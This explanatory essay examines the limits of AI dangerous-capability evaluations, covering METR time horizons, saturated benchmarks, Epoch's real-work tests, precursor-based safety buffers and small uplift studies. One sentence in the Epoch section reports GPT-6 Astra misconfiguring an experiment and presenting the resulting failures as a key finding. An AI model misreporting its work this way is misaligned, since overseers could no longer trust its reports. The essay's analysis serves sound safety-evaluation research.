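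Human time predicts models' success less well outside software. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a low correlation between the two on video understanding, and another group found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A tester who used the software horizon to judge what a model can do in a biology laboratory would be assuming that tasks that take people longer there are also harder for models, which nobody has shown.

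The human times are uncertain as well. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning a horizon of 27 hours into 12 or 62. The trend is therefore much better evidence than any single horizon, which is a problem for a developer whose safety policy depends on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

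### Tests that run out of room

Longer horizons are harder to measure. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the estimate was so uncertain because METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, had more often guessed how long the long tasks take humans, and was testing a model that could solve nearly every task in the set. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was much too low.

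New tasks are expensive. Timing four specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours would require 5,400 hours of work, not counting failed attempts. Other tests have reached their limit. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, which OpenAI describes as the most the test can measure. That result supports the upward inference about as strongly as a benchmark can, but ExploitBench can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

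Another difficulty is that a program can't grade much of the work that matters. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues still found models improving on tasks that are hard to score. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, is easier to apply where a computer can check the answer, so one would expect models to do better on checkable work.

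Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). People at Epoch graded the outputs against the standards they apply to employees. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average, but none of their outputs would have been acceptable without revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

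In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which uses a method based on item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score.

Some of the 17-point gap could be chance. The October test had five categories of work, so a model that did 50 points better in just one would gain ten points on average. But there are other signs that the index hides differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the previous generation's scores as 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A developer who cleared a model because it matched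 an older, harmless one on such an index could miss a large difference in how well the two complete real projects.

The same results bear on the upward inference, because models that had saturated hard benchmarks still failed every one of Epoch's tasks by the standard of a competent employee. Harmful projects also involve planning, judgement and noticing that something has gone wrong, so an exam score may exaggerate what a model can do unaided. This may offer only limited reassurance. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time, and an attacker, unlike an employer, may not mind sloppy work that succeeds.

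### Waiting for the warning signs

Developers test for dangerous abilities and also for precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities they expect to appear first. If a model lacks the precursor, the developer assumes it can safely train a somewhat stronger model before testing again. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, early policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind state this idea of a "safety buffer" openly, and it is implied in OpenAI's.

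The premise applies the downward inference to future models, and the paper describes several ways it could fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the time between tests. A single cause, such as a better training method, may produce both at once. Or the dangerous ability may come first, since models need not acquire abilities in the order that people do. The paper suggests that a model trained on genetic data as well as text might notice biological threats that human experts miss, and testers would not have thought of a precursor for that ability.

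METR's figures give an idea of how short the warning could be. Suppose a developer treats a 10-hour horizon as the warning sign for an ability that becomes dangerous at 40 hours. Going from 10 to 40 hours takes two doublings, or about seven months at the latest rate. But the estimated horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. At that pace, two doublings take four months, and a developer who tests every six months could miss the whole warning period. The uncertainty is as much of a problem, because the interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, was consistent with both a model that had not reached the warning sign and one already past the danger point.

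Precursors are most convincing when the harmful task requires them. A program that can't connect to a computer over a network can't attack it over that network. When the only link is that human experts usually learned the precursor before the harmful skill, testers need to check whether earlier models acquired similar harmless abilities in the same order. This takes little work compared with timing people on long tasks, and earlier models' results already exist for many benchmarks.

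### What people achieve with a model's help

Both inferences are about what the model can do alone. A person using the model can make up for some of its weaknesses, for example by handling equipment or noticing an absurd answer. A model that fails one step of a task may therefore still be enough help for someone who can do that step but not the others. An exam can also overstate how much a model would help a novice, who may not know what to ask or may believe a mistake that the model states confidently.

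Uplift studies measure this directly. Researchers give people a safe task that resembles a harmful one, let some of them use the model, and compare the results with those of people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend three groups: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone group shows whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed on its answer. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

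U = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. If nobody can do the task without the model and somebody can with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. When few people succeed alone, a small gain can produce a large ratio. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a ratio of 5 but adds only four successes per 100 people, while a rise from 20% to 60% gives a ratio of 3 and adds 40.

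Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of this kind. Six of them show how small the studies are, and how often developers leave out the number of people:

| Evaluation | People | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology research questions | 100 (25 per group) | 1.15, not significant |
| Meta, cybersecurity challenge | 62 | Not published, not significant |
| Anthropic, March 2025, expert questions | 30 (10 per group) | Not published, not significant |
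| Anthropic, May 2025, biology task | 24 (8 per group) | Not published, not significant |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025, planning task | Not published | 2.5, significant |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025, virology task | Not published | 1.97 |

In the full list, only evaluations that found no significant effect reported their sample sizes. The same model can also receive quite different figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a significant ratio of 2.1 on a planning task in its own system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks). The next system card gave it a ratio of 1.5, which was not significant, on a task that Vaccaro and colleagues describe in the same words. That difference is larger than the one between Opus 4 (1.82) and Opus 4.5 (1.97) on the virology task, so it would be rash to conclude from the virology figures that the newer model gives more help.

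A nonsignificant result is particularly weak evidence that a model has no effect when each group has only eight people. Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task alone and 50% succeed with the model. If the researchers record only success or failure and use a standard test (Fisher's exact test, two-sided, at the 5% level), a study with eight people per group would find a significant effect only about 22% of the time. Reaching 95%, the level Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, would take roughly 36 people per group. Graded scores carry more information than success or failure, so the real studies may have been more likely to detect an effect, but a developer shouldn't read a null result from 24 people as evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest equivalence tests instead, which check whether the data can exclude any effect large enough to matter.

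Evaluations that rely on experts' judgement can be similarly small. Google asked specialists to judge the accuracy of two early Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Even if a model had answered none of 50 randomly chosen questions correctly, its success rate on such questions could have been as high as 5.8%. Developers combine such results with other tests and safeguards, so no release decision depends on one of these numbers alone. But adding more small tests doesn't help much if they all rely on the assumption that a model that fails the easier part of a task cannot do the harder part.

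Uplift studies avoid that assumption but rely on others. The task must resemble the harmful one closely enough for the result to carry over, and the participants must resemble likely attackers, who may be more skilled or more persistent. The studies also take months, and all those in the table predate the current models. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using the relationship found in older models, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a threshold. This would save a great deal of time, but the prediction would be the same for any two models with the same scores, and Epoch's pair shows that two such models can perform very differently on real work.
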